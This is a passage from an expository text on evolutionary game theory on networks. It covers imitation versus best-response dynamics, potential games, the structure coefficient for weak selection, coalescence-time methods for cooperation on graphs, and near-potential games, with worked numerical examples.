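Differentiation requires players to recognise their neighbours and act towards each one separately. Szabó and Borsos note that in many biological and economic systems, a strategy is a type of species or behaviour that is the same in every interaction. A bird can't have bright feathers for one neighbour and dull ones for another. A company that adopts one accounting system has to use it with all its customers. In such cases the single strategy is a real constraint on the players, and a model with separate strategies would have equilibria they can't reach.

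Telling partners apart need not take much thought. The ability exists throughout nature, from single cells to humans, according to AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a report on work by Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel. In their models, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma evolved and persisted when individuals responded differently to different opponents.

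People can often choose either one action for all their neighbours or a separate action for each, but the setting may rule out one of these. In the experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, participants chose one action for all their neighbours, who were anonymous and could not be recognised from one round to the next. In *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, participants decided separately how much money to send to each person they were tied to. In Hauser et al. (2016), participants played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two neighbours on a ring, and also made a single contribution that benefited the whole group and could not be aimed at anyone.

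Even when people choose a separate action for each neighbour, their choice on one link may depend on what happens on other links if they consider their neighbours' total earnings. In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016), participants paid to help recipients of their choice, and in each round they could start or stop helping up to two people. They tended to start helping people who were worse off and stop helping people who were better off.

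Experiments have also tested whether people treat neighbours differently when they can. Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2013), in *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, placed each participant in two identical groups at once. In both a coordination game and a public goods game, most participants made different decisions for the two groups, depending on what the other members of each group did.

Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2015), in *Voluntary Cooperation in Local Public Goods Provision*, tested whether people make separate decisions in games whose payoffs are completely independent. Eight participants sat on a ring, and each chose two contributions from 0 to 9, one to a good shared with the left neighbour and one to a good shared with the right. In one version, a unit contributed to the good on one side returned 0.6 to each of the two people sharing it, and a unit contributed on the other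 side returned 0.8. If participants had treated the games separately, they would have contributed about as much on each side as people whose two goods both had that side's return. They contributed only 0.15 less than this on the 0.8 side but 0.65 more on the 0.6 side, which suggests that they raised the lower contribution towards the higher one. Their average contribution was 3.48, compared with 2.99 when both goods returned 0.7.

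## Imitation, and networks whose nodes are whole subpopulations

A potential suits update rules such as best response and logit choice, in which players compare what each of their own strategies would earn. An imitator instead compares its payoff with a neighbour's. The neighbour may earn more only because it has more helpful neighbours, and copying it can then lower both the imitator's payoff and the potential.

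### Cooperators who advance while the potential falls

In Nowak and May's 1992 lattice model, each player plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight nearest neighbours. As Szabó and Fáth describe the model, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b (more than 1) against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. After each round, all players update at once, each copying the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour when a cooperator earns slightly less than 0 against a defector, as in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma.

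In the strict version, the pair potential is 0 for two defectors and negative for any other pair, so the total potential is highest when everyone defects. This is also the only equilibrium, and under best response every player defects on its first turn.

Imitators can do the opposite. Suppose b is 1.6 and a straight front separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors. A defector at the front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.8. The cooperators facing it each have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5, so the defector copies them. If it switched alone, its payoff would fall from 4.8 to 3, and the potential would also fall by 1.8. But the whole row of defectors switches at once. For each player who switches, this creates four new links between cooperators and lowers the potential by 2.4. The new front is also straight, so the cooperators advance another row in the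 next round.

Cooperators advance along straight fronts when b is below 5/3, because a cooperator at the front then earns 5, which is more than the 3b a defector there earns. The front stands still when b is between 5/3 and 8/3. Defectors advance when b is above 8/3, because a defector at the front then earns more than the cooperators behind the front, who earn 8.

A lone defector among cooperators also fails to spread if b is between 1 and 7/5. At b = 1.1 it earns 8.8 and its neighbours earn 7 each, so all eight copy it. In the resulting block of nine, each defector has fewer cooperators to exploit, and those at the corners earn 5.5 and those at the sides 3.3. Each of the eight has a cooperating neighbour who earns at least 6, so they all return to cooperation. The block alternates between one defector and nine forever.

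Blume's formula for the long-run distribution fails here too. It gives every profile a positive probability, but imitators who all play alike never change again. (Under weak selection, when the game has only a slight effect on who copies whom, other methods can handle imitators on a network.)

Networks do not always favour cooperation when players imitate one another. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) adds a third strategy, quasi-cooperation, to a Prisoner's Dilemma. For some parameter values, quasi-cooperators survive in a well-mixed population, but defectors prevail when imitators play on a network. On the same network, short-sighted best response restores a balance between the strategies.

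### Strategies that die out

Imitation itself also restricts the strategy set, since a strategy that has died out cannot return. If one strategy disappears from rock-paper-scissors, the remaining game has a potential, but which strategy disappears depends on the starting profile, the order of revision and chance, not on the modeller's choice.

The potential of the remaining game still does not predict what imitators on a network will do. For example, Nowak and May's game has only two strategies, yet its cooperators spread even though this lowers the potential.

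### When everyone faces the same mix

In a large well-mixed population, the same Prisoner's Dilemma ends with everyone defecting, even if the players imitate. All players there face the same mix of opponents, so a defector who switched to cooperating would earn what cooperators already earn. An imitator therefore makes the same payoff comparison as a best-responder, and a potential can describe it.

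A population game makes this precise. It has so many players that no single one affects the shares x₁, x₂, … of players on each strategy. The reward rᵢ(x) for playing strategy i depends only on these shares. A list of shares is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns the highest reward available. The game has a potential Φ if, for every two strategies i and j,

rⱼ(x) − rᵢ(x) = ∂Φ/∂xⱼ − ∂Φ/∂xᵢ.

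This means that if a very small share ε of the players moves from i to j, Φ changes by ε times the difference in reward. If the players meet at random to play a symmetric game with an exact potential, Φ is half the average pair potential of two randomly chosen players. For the stag hunt with a share x on C,

Φ = −0.05x² − 0.6x(1 − x).

This is 0 when everyone plays D, −0.05 when everyone plays C, and lowest at the threshold x = 6/11. Counting the players on C also gives far fewer possible states than listing each player's strategy, since with thirty players the count can take only 31 values.

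Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, prove that imitators in such games settle. Players meet at random, and a player on strategy i who meets one on j copies it at a rate fᵢⱼ. The only condition is that copying runs faster towards the strategy with the higher reward than away from it. Φ then rises at the rate

½ × (sum over all i and j of xᵢxⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ)(fⱼᵢ − fᵢⱼ)).

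The two brackets always have the same sign, so Φ never falls, and it stops rising only when all strategies in use have the same payoff.

Such a state need not be an equilibrium, because an unused strategy might earn more. Zino and colleagues show that the population cannot approach such a state if some players started on a strategy that would earn the most there. Φ is higher at all nearby states in which some players use that strategy. In this model, a strategy in use at the start never completely disappears and Φ never falls, so the population cannot converge to the state where Φ is lower. It therefore converges to the Nash equilibria of the game restricted to the strategies present at the start.

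*Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2021) illustrates the restriction with a traffic game. Drivers choose among three roads, whose costs are 2, 4 and 6 times the share of drivers on them. If all three roads are in use at the start, the shares converge to 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and each driver's cost is about 1.09. If nobody starts on the first road, imitators never switch to it. The shares on the other two roads converge to 3/5 and 2/5, and each driver's cost is 2.4, although the empty first road would cost nothing.

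### Subpopulations that play with each other

Wu and Zusai (2019), in *A potential game approach to modelling evolution in a connected society*, build a network whose nodes are large groups. Groups p and q are connected with strength gₚq, which is the same in both directions and can be negative. A member of group p earns the sum of its payoffs against every group q, each multiplied by gₚq.

If the base game has a potential, so does the game played by the whole society. As on a network of individuals, the connections must be symmetric and the potential is a sum over links. Each pair of groups contributes the pair potential averaged over their members, multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and the strength of their connection. Each group's connection with itself contributes half of the corresponding term.

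In one of their examples, two groups play a game in which matching pays 1 and differing pays 0. Connections have strength 1 within each group and −β between the groups, so people want to match their own group and differ from the other. Suppose β is 0.5 and the groups make up 70% and 30% of society. If everyone plays A, a member of the minority earns 0.3 from its own group and loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from the other, for a total of −0.05. Playing B would earn 0, so the minority switches to B. Once the groups play different strategies, a member of the minority earns 0.3 and would earn −0.35 by switching back.

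Wu and Zusai prove that this polarised state is stable for every positive β. Agreement across the whole society is stable only if β is below 1 and each group's share is above β/(1 + β), which is one third in the example. The potential is 0.29 in the polarised state and 0.185 when everyone agrees.

If people can also change groups, the only stable states have everyone in one group and playing the same strategy. The potential of the polarised state is half the sum of the squared group sizes, so it increases as the groups become more unequal.

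The general convergence theorem requires two properties of the update rule. On average, changes must go towards higher payoffs, and the population may stay unchanged only when everyone is playing a best response. Imitation has the first property but not the second, because people cannot copy a best response that nobody uses. If people can also change groups, the second property need only hold when they can revise their strategy and group together, and they may imitate at other times.

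The imitators in this model must also copy members of their own group when group membership is fixed. In the polarised society, the majority earns 0.7 and the minority 0.3. A member of the minority who copied the majority would earn −0.35, so copying a higher earner from another group can lower the copier's payoff, as it can on Nowak and May's lattice.

### Communities that limit who copies whom

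Como and colleagues avoid this flaw by separating the game from the copying. Rewards depend only on each strategy's share of the whole population, so a strategy earns the same in every community. The network determines only how often members of one community meet and copy members of another.

They prove convergence in potential games if the community network is connected and undirected, meaning that contact between any two communities is equally strong in both directions. Players on strategy i then look at players on j as often as players on j look at players on i, so the net movement between two strategies is towards the one with the higher reward, and the potential never falls. Suppose there are finitely many Nash equilibria and each uses all the strategies. If every strategy is in use in at least one community at the start, the share of the population using each strategy then converges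 to its value at one of these equilibria. For other games with three or more strategies, the theorem does not rule out convergence to some states in which an unused strategy would earn more.

With the three roads and two connected communities, the total shares again converge to 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The shares within each community depend on the copying rule. If drivers copy only someone with a lower cost, copying stops when the costs are equal, and the communities can keep different shares. If they sometimes copy drivers with the same cost, both communities end up with the same shares. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, and in simulations with two communities the shares keep oscillating.

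Como and colleagues also give counterexamples on other networks. In one, strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategy 0 always earns 0, and players copy the better strategy twice as readily as the worse one. If two communities have no contact, one can stay on strategy 0 forever while the other is on strategy 1.

One-way contact does not solve this. Suppose community A has 70% of the population and community B has 30%. Everyone in A starts on strategy 0 and never observes members of B. Members of B can copy members of A, with a contact strength of 0.2, compared with 1 inside each community. Strategy 1 then never reaches A, and A's influence keeps nearly half of B, or 14% of the total population, on strategy 0. In total, 84% of the population stays on the worse strategy, although some members of B always use the better one. If even a few members of A started on strategy 1, it would take over A.

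Two-way contact of unequal strength can also make the potential fall. In another example, each strategy's reward is the share of players on the other one, so an even split is an equilibrium and maximises the potential. Two communities of equal size, A and B, start on opposite strategies, and members of A copy members of B twice as strongly as members of B copy members of A. More players leave A's strategy than join it, so the population moves away from the equilibrium and the potential falls. In a network of individuals, a game on a single link with unequal weights always had a weighted potential, because the weights affected only payoffs. Here they affect who copies whom, even when all rewards are equal.

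### Positions, small groups and chance

Strategy shares leave out where the players are. On Nowak and May's lattice with b = 2, nine cooperators in a three-by-three block survive forever among defectors. The central cooperator earns 8, more than any defector, and the other eight keep cooperating because they are all its neighbours. Nine cooperators scattered far apart earn 0 each and disappear after one round. The share of cooperators is the same in both cases, so any model based only on shares predicts the same outcome for both.

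In small groups, players also don't all face the same mix of strategies, because no player meets itself. If two of three stag hunters on a triangle play C, imitators move towards D even though the hunter on D would gain by switching, much as in the four-player network at the beginning. In a large population with two thirds on C, imitators would move towards C. When n hunters are all linked to one another, the share on C must exceed 6/11 + 10/(11n) before cooperators earn more than defectors. The second term is 0.30 for three players, 0.03 for thirty, and negligible for a thousand.

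The equations also leave out chance. *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* (Zino, Como and Fagnani, 2018) studies finite populations in which players sometimes copy a strategy that earns less. One strategy eventually takes over. If no uniform state is stable, then with probability approaching 1 as the population grows, the takeover needs a time at least exponential in the number of players, and the population spends nearly all of that time near local maxima of the potential. In the stag hunt the uniform states are stable, so the takeover can happen quickly.

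Chance can also correct the equations' prediction. In one of the paper's examples, strategy 2 always earns 9, and strategy 1 earns

9 − (4x − 3)(4x − 1)²,

where x is the share on strategy 1. The two rewards are equal at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, and strategy 1 earns more at every other share below 3/4. According to the equations, a population that starts below 1/4 rises to 1/4 and stays there. In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 players, random fluctuations soon carried the share past 1/4, and it then rose to 3/4 and remained near it.

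Zino and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of about 5,000 players who could copy only their neighbours on a random network or a square lattice. The players' payoffs still depended on the share of the whole population using each strategy, so these simulations do not cover games like Nowak and May's, in which payoffs are local too.

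## Two strategies under weak selection: one formula for many networks

Players on a network who imitate their neighbours can lower a potential, so the potential does not govern their behaviour. But if nobody ever tries a new strategy, noisy imitation in a finite population always ends with everyone playing the same strategy, and we can ask which strategy is more likely to take over. Under weak selection, where the game only slightly changes a strategy's chance of being copied, we can compute the answer efficiently for two strategies on almost any network.

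### A newcomer's chance of taking over

Suppose everyone plays D and one player, picked at random, switches to C. The fixation probability of C is the chance that C spreads from this player to the whole population. If payoffs had no effect on copying, it would be 1/n in a population of n. Everyone's strategy would eventually trace back to a single one of the n starting players, and C would take over if that player was the one who switched.

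The most common rule in this literature is death-birth updating. At each step, one random player copies a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to 1 + δf, where f is that neighbour's average payoff over its links and δ is the strength of selection. The player's own payoff does not affect the choice. The name comes from the biological version, in which the player dies and a neighbour's offspring replaces it. In the four-player network from the beginning, players 2 and 3 play C and earn 0.2 on average, while player 4 plays D and earns 0. When player 1 revises, it copies C with probability 66.7% if δ is 0 and 67.1% if δ is 0.1.

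The exact fixation probability for n players comes from solving a system of linear equations with 2ⁿ − 2 unknowns, one for each mixed profile. In *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs*, Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2016) solved such systems for up to 23 players in a few minutes on a laptop. For 20 players, a full table of the moves between profiles would need about 8,800 gigabytes. Storing only the moves that can occur cuts this to 168 megabytes, but the requirement more than doubles with each extra player.

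### Which exact questions are hard

Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, proved that a cleverer method is unlikely to help in general with deciding whether a newcomer can take over at all, or with estimating its probability of doing so to within a small error. In their model, a player first reproduces with a probability proportional to its reproductive rate, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour.

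| Reproductive rate | Can the newcomer take over? | How likely is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff, or 0 if that is negative | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| The same, but players play on one network and spread on another | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rises exponentially with total payoff | Easy | As hard as with total payoff |
| Fixed for each strategy | Easy | Not settled |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and #P.

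One of their games suffices to prove the hardness in the first row. Newcomers earn 1 from each resident neighbour and −1 from each newcomer neighbour, and residents always earn 0. Residents therefore never reproduce, and a newcomer does so only while fewer than half its neighbours are newcomers. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues translate a logical formula into a network on which the newcomers can take over if and only if some assignment makes the formula true. For the harder question, they build networks whose fixation probability can be used to calculate the number of ways to pair up the members of two groups. Counting these pairings is a standard #P-complete problem.

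The first question is easy when every rate is positive, because the newcomer can take over any connected undirected network. Both questions are easy in a well-mixed population, because counting the newcomers is enough. For strategies with fixed rates, *Evolutionary dynamics of mutants that modify population structure* notes that efficient approximations exist when all links run both ways. These results do not rule out an efficient method for small δ.

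### One coefficient for two strategies

Under weak selection, the whole effect of the network on which strategy does better comes down to one number. Let a be the payoff of C against C, b of C against D, c of D against C and d of D against D. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that selection favours C over D if and only if

σa + b > c + σd.

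The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the number of players and the mutation rate (how often players adopt a random strategy), but not on the payoffs. "Favours" means that C's long-run average share is above one half. When mutations are very rare, this is the same as C having a higher fixation probability than D.

The proof starts without selection, where the average share of C is one half because the two strategies differ only in name. Weak selection of strength δ shifts this share by an amount linear in the payoffs, so the condition for C to exceed one half must have the form k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d. Swapping the names of the strategies shows that D exceeds one half if k₁d + k₂c > k₃b + k₄a. C and D cannot both exceed one half, so this must be the first inequality reversed. Therefore k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃, and dividing by k₂ leaves one coefficient, σ = k₁/k₂.

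The theorem assumes that transition probabilities vary smoothly with δ and that the update rule treats the two strategies alike. It also assumes that C is not at a disadvantage in a game where only C players who meet D players receive a payoff. This last assumption fixes the direction of the inequality.

In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and the condition reduces to risk dominance. The stag hunt, with payoffs 1, −0.6, 0.5 and 0, needs σ above 1.1 for C to do better. Logit choice with very high noise also gives σ = 1, on every network, because each neighbour is about as likely to play C as D. C then does better when a + b exceeds c + d. Copying makes neighbours more likely to play the same strategy. This gives more weight to the payoffs they earn when they match, so σ can rise above 1.

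### Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours

The donation game is the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost of 1 to give the other player a benefit of R, so the four payoffs are R − 1, −1, R and 0. With these payoffs and σ above 1, the condition for selection to favour cooperation becomes that R is greater than the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

On a regular network where each player has k neighbours, under death-birth updating and with rare mutation, the condition is

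R > (n − 2)/(n/k − 2).

The formula is stricter in small populations. With 100 players and four neighbours each, the benefit must be more than 98/23, or about 4.26, times the cost. With 10,000 players the figure is 4.002, close to the large-population rule from a 2006 paper by Hisashi Ohtsuki, Nowak and others, that the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours. If players are linked to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough.

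We can also convert the critical ratio back into σ, which is (k + 1)/(k − 1) on a large regular network, and apply σ to other games. In the stag hunt, selection then favours C on any large regular network where each player has fewer than 21 neighbours. Under logit choice with a single strategy per player, all-D was more probable than all-C on every network, so the same payoffs on the same lattice give opposite results depending on whether players copy others or use logit choice.

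In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, selection favours cooperation only if σ is above 2.5. A ring of n players has σ = 3 − 8/n, which is above 2.5 when n is greater than 16. A square lattice with four neighbours each has σ of at most 5/3, so selection doesn't favour cooperation there at any size.

### Tracing strategies back in time

All these results are for regular networks. Benjamin Allen recalls in *A most cooperative network* that many researchers, himself included, thought the problem was intractable for irregular ones. Allen, Lippner and colleagues then solved it for every connected network with two-way links, weighted or not, in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016).

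Each player has a weight proportional to its number of neighbours (or to the total strength of its links), and the analysis follows C players' share of the total weight. This share ends at 1 if C takes over and at 0 if it dies out, so its expected final value is C's fixation probability. Without selection, the share does not change on average, because a player with d neighbours copies each of them with probability 1/d and has a weight proportional to d. The effects of copying in the two directions along a link therefore cancel on average.

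With a small δ, the share does drift. When a player revises, its neighbours, which are two steps from each other, compete to be copied. The expected drift is therefore δ times the difference between what cooperators earn and what players two steps away from them earn. To first order in δ, we can add up this drift along the histories the population would have had without the game. The game changes the weight of each history but not the histories themselves, so one calculation per network covers every benefit and cost.

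What remains is to find how long each pair of players spends on different strategies when payoffs have no effect. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Followed backwards, these lines of descent are random walks on the network, and once two of them meet they stay together. Allen and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps that players i and j spend on different strategies equals the expected time until their two walks meet. This is the coalescence time τᵢⱼ, and it satisfies

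τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ × (average of τ after i's walk moves + average of τ after j's walk moves),

with τ equal to 0 when the walks are at the same place. There is one equation for each pair of players, which makes 435 for 30 players, compared with more than a billion for the exact fixation probability.

Now let tₙ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps, and T the time until the population is uniform. A cooperator pays the cost for the whole time T, and receives a neighbour's benefit for a time T − t₁. A player two steps away pays for a time T − t₂ and receives benefits for a time T − t₃, since its neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. Selection favours cooperation if

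−T + R(T − t₁) > −(T − t₂) + R(T − t₃).

T cancels, which leaves R(t₃ − t₁) > t₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, the critical ratio is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

On a regular network t₁ is n − 1, t₂ is n − 2 and t₃ is n + n/k − 3. With 100 players and four neighbours each, these are 99, 98 and 122, which give the 98/23 found earlier.

Four players on a path, numbered from one end to the other, are enough to show the irregular case. By symmetry there are only four unknowns:

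- τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4
- τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2
- τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃
- τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4 + τ₂₃/2

The solution is τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₂₃ = 23/7, τ₁₄ = 39/7 and τ₁₃ = 32/7. Averaging over walks gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21, so the critical ratio is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 4. The path is the only one of the six connected four-player networks on which selection can favour cooperation.

### Shapes that help or hinder cooperation

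The table gives critical ratios from Allen and colleagues' formulas for large networks under death-birth updating.

| Network | Critical benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Regular, four equal links each | 4 |
| Regular, four links each, one of them ten times as strong | 1.64 |
| Star | None |
| Star whose outer players are also linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars joined at their centres | 2.5 |
| Many stars whose centres are all linked to one another | 1.5 |

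On a star, a walk with an odd number of steps ends at a random outer player if it starts at the centre, and at the centre if it starts at an outer player. Walks of one and three steps therefore have the same distribution of endpoints, so t₃ equals t₁ and a larger benefit does not help cooperation.

Strong links between pairs help cooperation because the benefit a cooperator gives then tends to come back. In large networks where no player has too much weight, the critical ratio is 1 divided by a weighted average of the probability that a neighbour picked by a player picks that player in return. If every player has k equal links, this probability is 1/k.

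Allen and colleagues also computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. About 71% allowed selection to favour cooperation, and in all of these the ratio was above the average number of neighbours. The last row of the table is an exception, since the players there have two neighbours on average. Knowing how many neighbours each player has is not enough to determine the critical ratio, since some pairs of six-player networks have the same list of degrees but different ratios.

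The outcome depends on the update rule as well as the network. In birth-death updating, a player reproduces in proportion to its rate and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, so players one step apart compete. On a regular network, the factor multiplying R is then t₂ − t₁, which is −1, so a larger benefit hurts cooperators. Allen and colleagues give formulas for this rule, summed payoffs, mutation, and separate networks for play and copying.

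### From exponential to polynomial cost

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) extends the method to any starting profile and a much larger class of models. The population has a fixed size and structure, which can include one-way links. At least one player must be able to spread its strategy to everyone, and the copying must not depend on strategies when δ is 0 and must vary smoothly with δ. With one-way links, the players' weights come from another system of linear equations, with one equation per player, and are no longer proportional to their numbers of neighbours.

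The amount of computation depends on what McAvoy and Allen call the degree D of the process, the largest number of players whose strategies matter jointly for the first-order effect of selection on who copies whom. Computing the fixation probability requires solving a system of on the order of nᴰ⁺¹ equations. In the donation game, each neighbour contributes separately to a player's payoff, so D is 1 and there are about n² equations. In a general two-strategy game, the payoff from a link can depend on both players' strategies together, so D is 2 and there are about n³. On the undirected networks that Allen and colleagues study, the equations for pairs of players are enough to find which strategy has the higher fixation probability, because σ does not depend on the game and can be calculated from the donation game.

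Two 2026 papers extend the method to richer interactions. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* covers games that change with play, which requires meeting times for three random walks as well as for two. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* uses meeting times to derive a critical ratio for players who compare themselves with others.

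### What the direction of selection leaves out

These effects are small. With 100 players, four neighbours each, R = 5 and δ = 0.01, the first-order formula gives a lone cooperator a fixation probability of 1.085%, compared with 1% without selection. Cooperation is favoured but still dies out almost 99 times out of 100. Allen and colleagues simulated irregular networks of 100 players and found that the predicted critical ratio remained accurate at δ = 0.025 with a cost of 1. How well such results hold under stronger selection has to be checked case by case.

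The strategy with the higher fixation probability can still have one below the neutral value 1/n. In the donation game, if C's fixation probability is higher than D's, then C's is above 1/n and D's is below it. But in a stag hunt in a large well-mixed population under weak selection, a lone stag hunter among hare hunters and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters can both have fixation probabilities below 1/n.

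The fixation probability also doesn't measure how long fixation takes. Kopfová and Tkadlec (2024), in *Colonization times in Moran process on graphs*, report that when newcomers have a fixed advantage, taking over a population of size n takes about n log n steps if it is well mixed and about n² on a ring. On some networks with one-way links it can take exponentially many steps, and no efficient way to compute this time for such networks is known.

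Following the dynamics over time requires a further approximation. In 2006 Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that, on large regular networks with few short loops, weak selection changes the shares of the strategies roughly as in a well-mixed population with a modified payoff table. For stag hunters with four neighbours each under death-birth updating, the payoff for C against D changes from −0.6 to −0.21, and the payoff for D against C from 0.5 to 0.11. C then spreads once its share is above 19%, rather than 55%. *Replicator dynamics on heterogeneous networks*, published in 2025 in the Journal of Mathematical Biology, extends this approach to any number of strategies on irregular networks, for players who compare payoffs with a neighbour. Its modified table uses the average and variance of the number of neighbours, so it is the same for networks that differ only in how the links are arranged.

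### More strategies and larger groups

With three or more strategies, one coefficient is generally not enough. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, proved in 2011 that two are, however many strategies there are. The first plays the role of σ in comparisons between pairs of strategies, and the second measures how a strategy does when all are equally common. Both can be found from games with three strategies. When mutations are very rare, the second coefficient vanishes, and a strategy has more than an equal share on average if

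σ × (its payoff against itself) + (average of its row) > (average of its column) + σ × (average payoff of matching pairs).

In the loner game from earlier, defectors, cooperators and loners earn 4, 3 and 2 when averaged over the three possible opponents, and their opponents earn 1, 6 and 2. Two players with the same strategy earn 10/3 on average. Defectors make up more than a third of the population if σ is below 9/7, cooperators do if σ is above 9/11, and loners never do. On a large regular network under death-birth updating, σ is above 9/7 when players have fewer than eight neighbours, so selection then works against defectors.

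The cyclic part of a payoff table, which rules out an exact potential, drops out of this condition because its rows, columns and diagonal each sum to zero. It drops out for the same reason when mutations are common. To first order in δ, adding rock-paper-scissors to a game therefore does not change any strategy's average share, although with stronger selection it can produce lasting oscillations. Games without a potential are tractable under weak selection partly because the cyclic part, which makes them difficult, has no first-order effect on these averages.

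The coefficients can be hard to calculate. *Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* notes that exact values are known for only a few models, and calculates them for populations divided into groups of any finite size.

Games in larger groups need more coefficients even with two strategies. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* finds them for a ring on which each player plays one game with its two neighbours. Let aⱼ be the payoff of an A player when j of the other two play A, and bⱼ that of a B player. On a long ring, selection favours A if

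a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₀.

These are the payoffs that matter at the boundary between a stretch of A players and a stretch of B players. If the B player at the boundary revises, it copies either an A neighbour who earns a₁ or a B neighbour who earns b₀. If the A player at the boundary revises, it copies either an A neighbour who earns a₂ or a B neighbour who earns b₁.

In a three-player linear public goods game, someone maximizing their own payoff contributes only if the multiplier r is above 3. Under weak selection on the ring, r above 1.5 is enough.

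## Games that nearly have a potential

The conditions for an exact potential are equations, so a small change to a single payoff can break them. A small cyclic part may still leave an ordinal potential, as the stag hunters' side bets did, but only if it reverses no profitable switch. Otherwise, the players may not reach an equilibrium, but they often still end up at profiles where nobody could gain much by switching.

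### The distance to the nearest potential game

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, compare how much a player would gain from the same switch of strategy in two games. The distance between the games is the largest difference in this gain over all switches that a single player can make. The distance from a game to the nearest game with an exact potential, which recent papers write as α, can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers do reliably.

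For two players with two strategies each, α can be calculated directly from the four-step loop. Suppose the stag is worth 1 to the first hunter and 1.2 to the second, so that the gains around the loop add up to 0.2. In a potential game they would add up to zero, so at least one of the four gains must change by 0.05 or more. Lowering all four by 0.05 is enough, so α is 0.05.

Games that are close to each other can behave very differently if neither is close to a potential game. In an example by Candogan and colleagues, two players choose A or B:

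| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1, 0 | 0.01, 2 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Best-response play ends with both players on B. If the 0.01 becomes −0.01, player 1 leaves that profile, player 2 then switches back to A, and they cycle through all four profiles forever, with player 2 gaining 2 on one of the switches. Both games are a distance of about 1 from the nearest potential game.

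### What best response still guarantees

Candogan and colleagues prove that players who revise one at a time, in random order, eventually stay among profiles where nobody can gain more than α times the number of profiles by switching. To see why, suppose that the players never settle. They then keep returning to the same profiles, so every switch they keep making lies on a loop of profitable switches. We can choose a loop that visits no profile twice, so it has at most as many steps as there are profiles. In the nearest potential game, the gains around this loop add up to zero. Each real gain is at most α larger, so the real gains add up to at most α times the number of steps. None of them is negative, so no single gain can exceed that total.

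In one example, three stag hunters sit on a triangle. Each values a stag at 1.2 when hunting with the next player clockwise and at 1 when hunting with the other. A hunter whose neighbours disagree gains 0.1 by copying the next player. The hunters therefore behave like those on the one-way ring, and six switches, each with a gain of 0.1, can bring them back to where they started. The six gains would add up to zero in a potential game, so α is at least 0.1. It is exactly 0.1, because the game in which both hunters on every link value the stag at 1.1 has a potential and is within 0.1 of this one.

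With eight profiles, the theorem implies that the hunters end up where none of them can gain more than 0.8 by switching strategy. In every mixed profile, one hunter plays differently from its two neighbours and would gain 1.2 by matching them. The hunters therefore end up in one of the two uniform profiles, both of which are equilibria.

The random order matters. If the hunters start from CCD and revise in the repeating order 2, 3, 1, they cycle through the six profiles forever. The hunter whose turn it is gains 0.1, while the hunter who could gain 1.2 never has the turn. Candogan and colleagues remark that their assumption of random order can be relaxed, but this example shows that not every order works.

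The bound also grows with the number of profiles, which makes it useless for large networks. With 30 hunters on a ring, each preferring the next player in the same way, α is still at most 0.1, but the bound on the remaining gains is more than 100 million.

### Players who ignore small gains

With a little inertia, the bound no longer depends on the number of profiles. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lets players switch only if they gain more than α + ε, where ε is any positive number. Each switch then raises the potential of the nearby game by more than ε, so switching must eventually stop, and it stops where nobody can gain more than α + ε.

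On the ring of 30, suppose hunters ignore gains of up to 0.15, so ε is 0.05. In the nearby game, each link adds 0 to the potential if its players agree and −0.6 if they differ, so the total lies between −18 and 0. The hunters stop after at most 360 switches, whatever order they switch in. On the triangle, they stop after one switch.

Rokade and colleagues study players who choose a number from an interval, such as an opinion or a level of effort. Player i's payoff has a part that depends only on its own choice aᵢ, plus aᵢ times the weighted sum of its neighbours' choices. Giving both players on a link the average of their two weights produces a game with a potential. If all choices lie between −1 and 1, this potential describes each player's gains to within

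α = the largest total, over all players i, of |wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ| summed over i's links.

The error therefore depends on how lopsided a player's own links are, and it does not grow with the population if the number of lopsided links per player stays the same.

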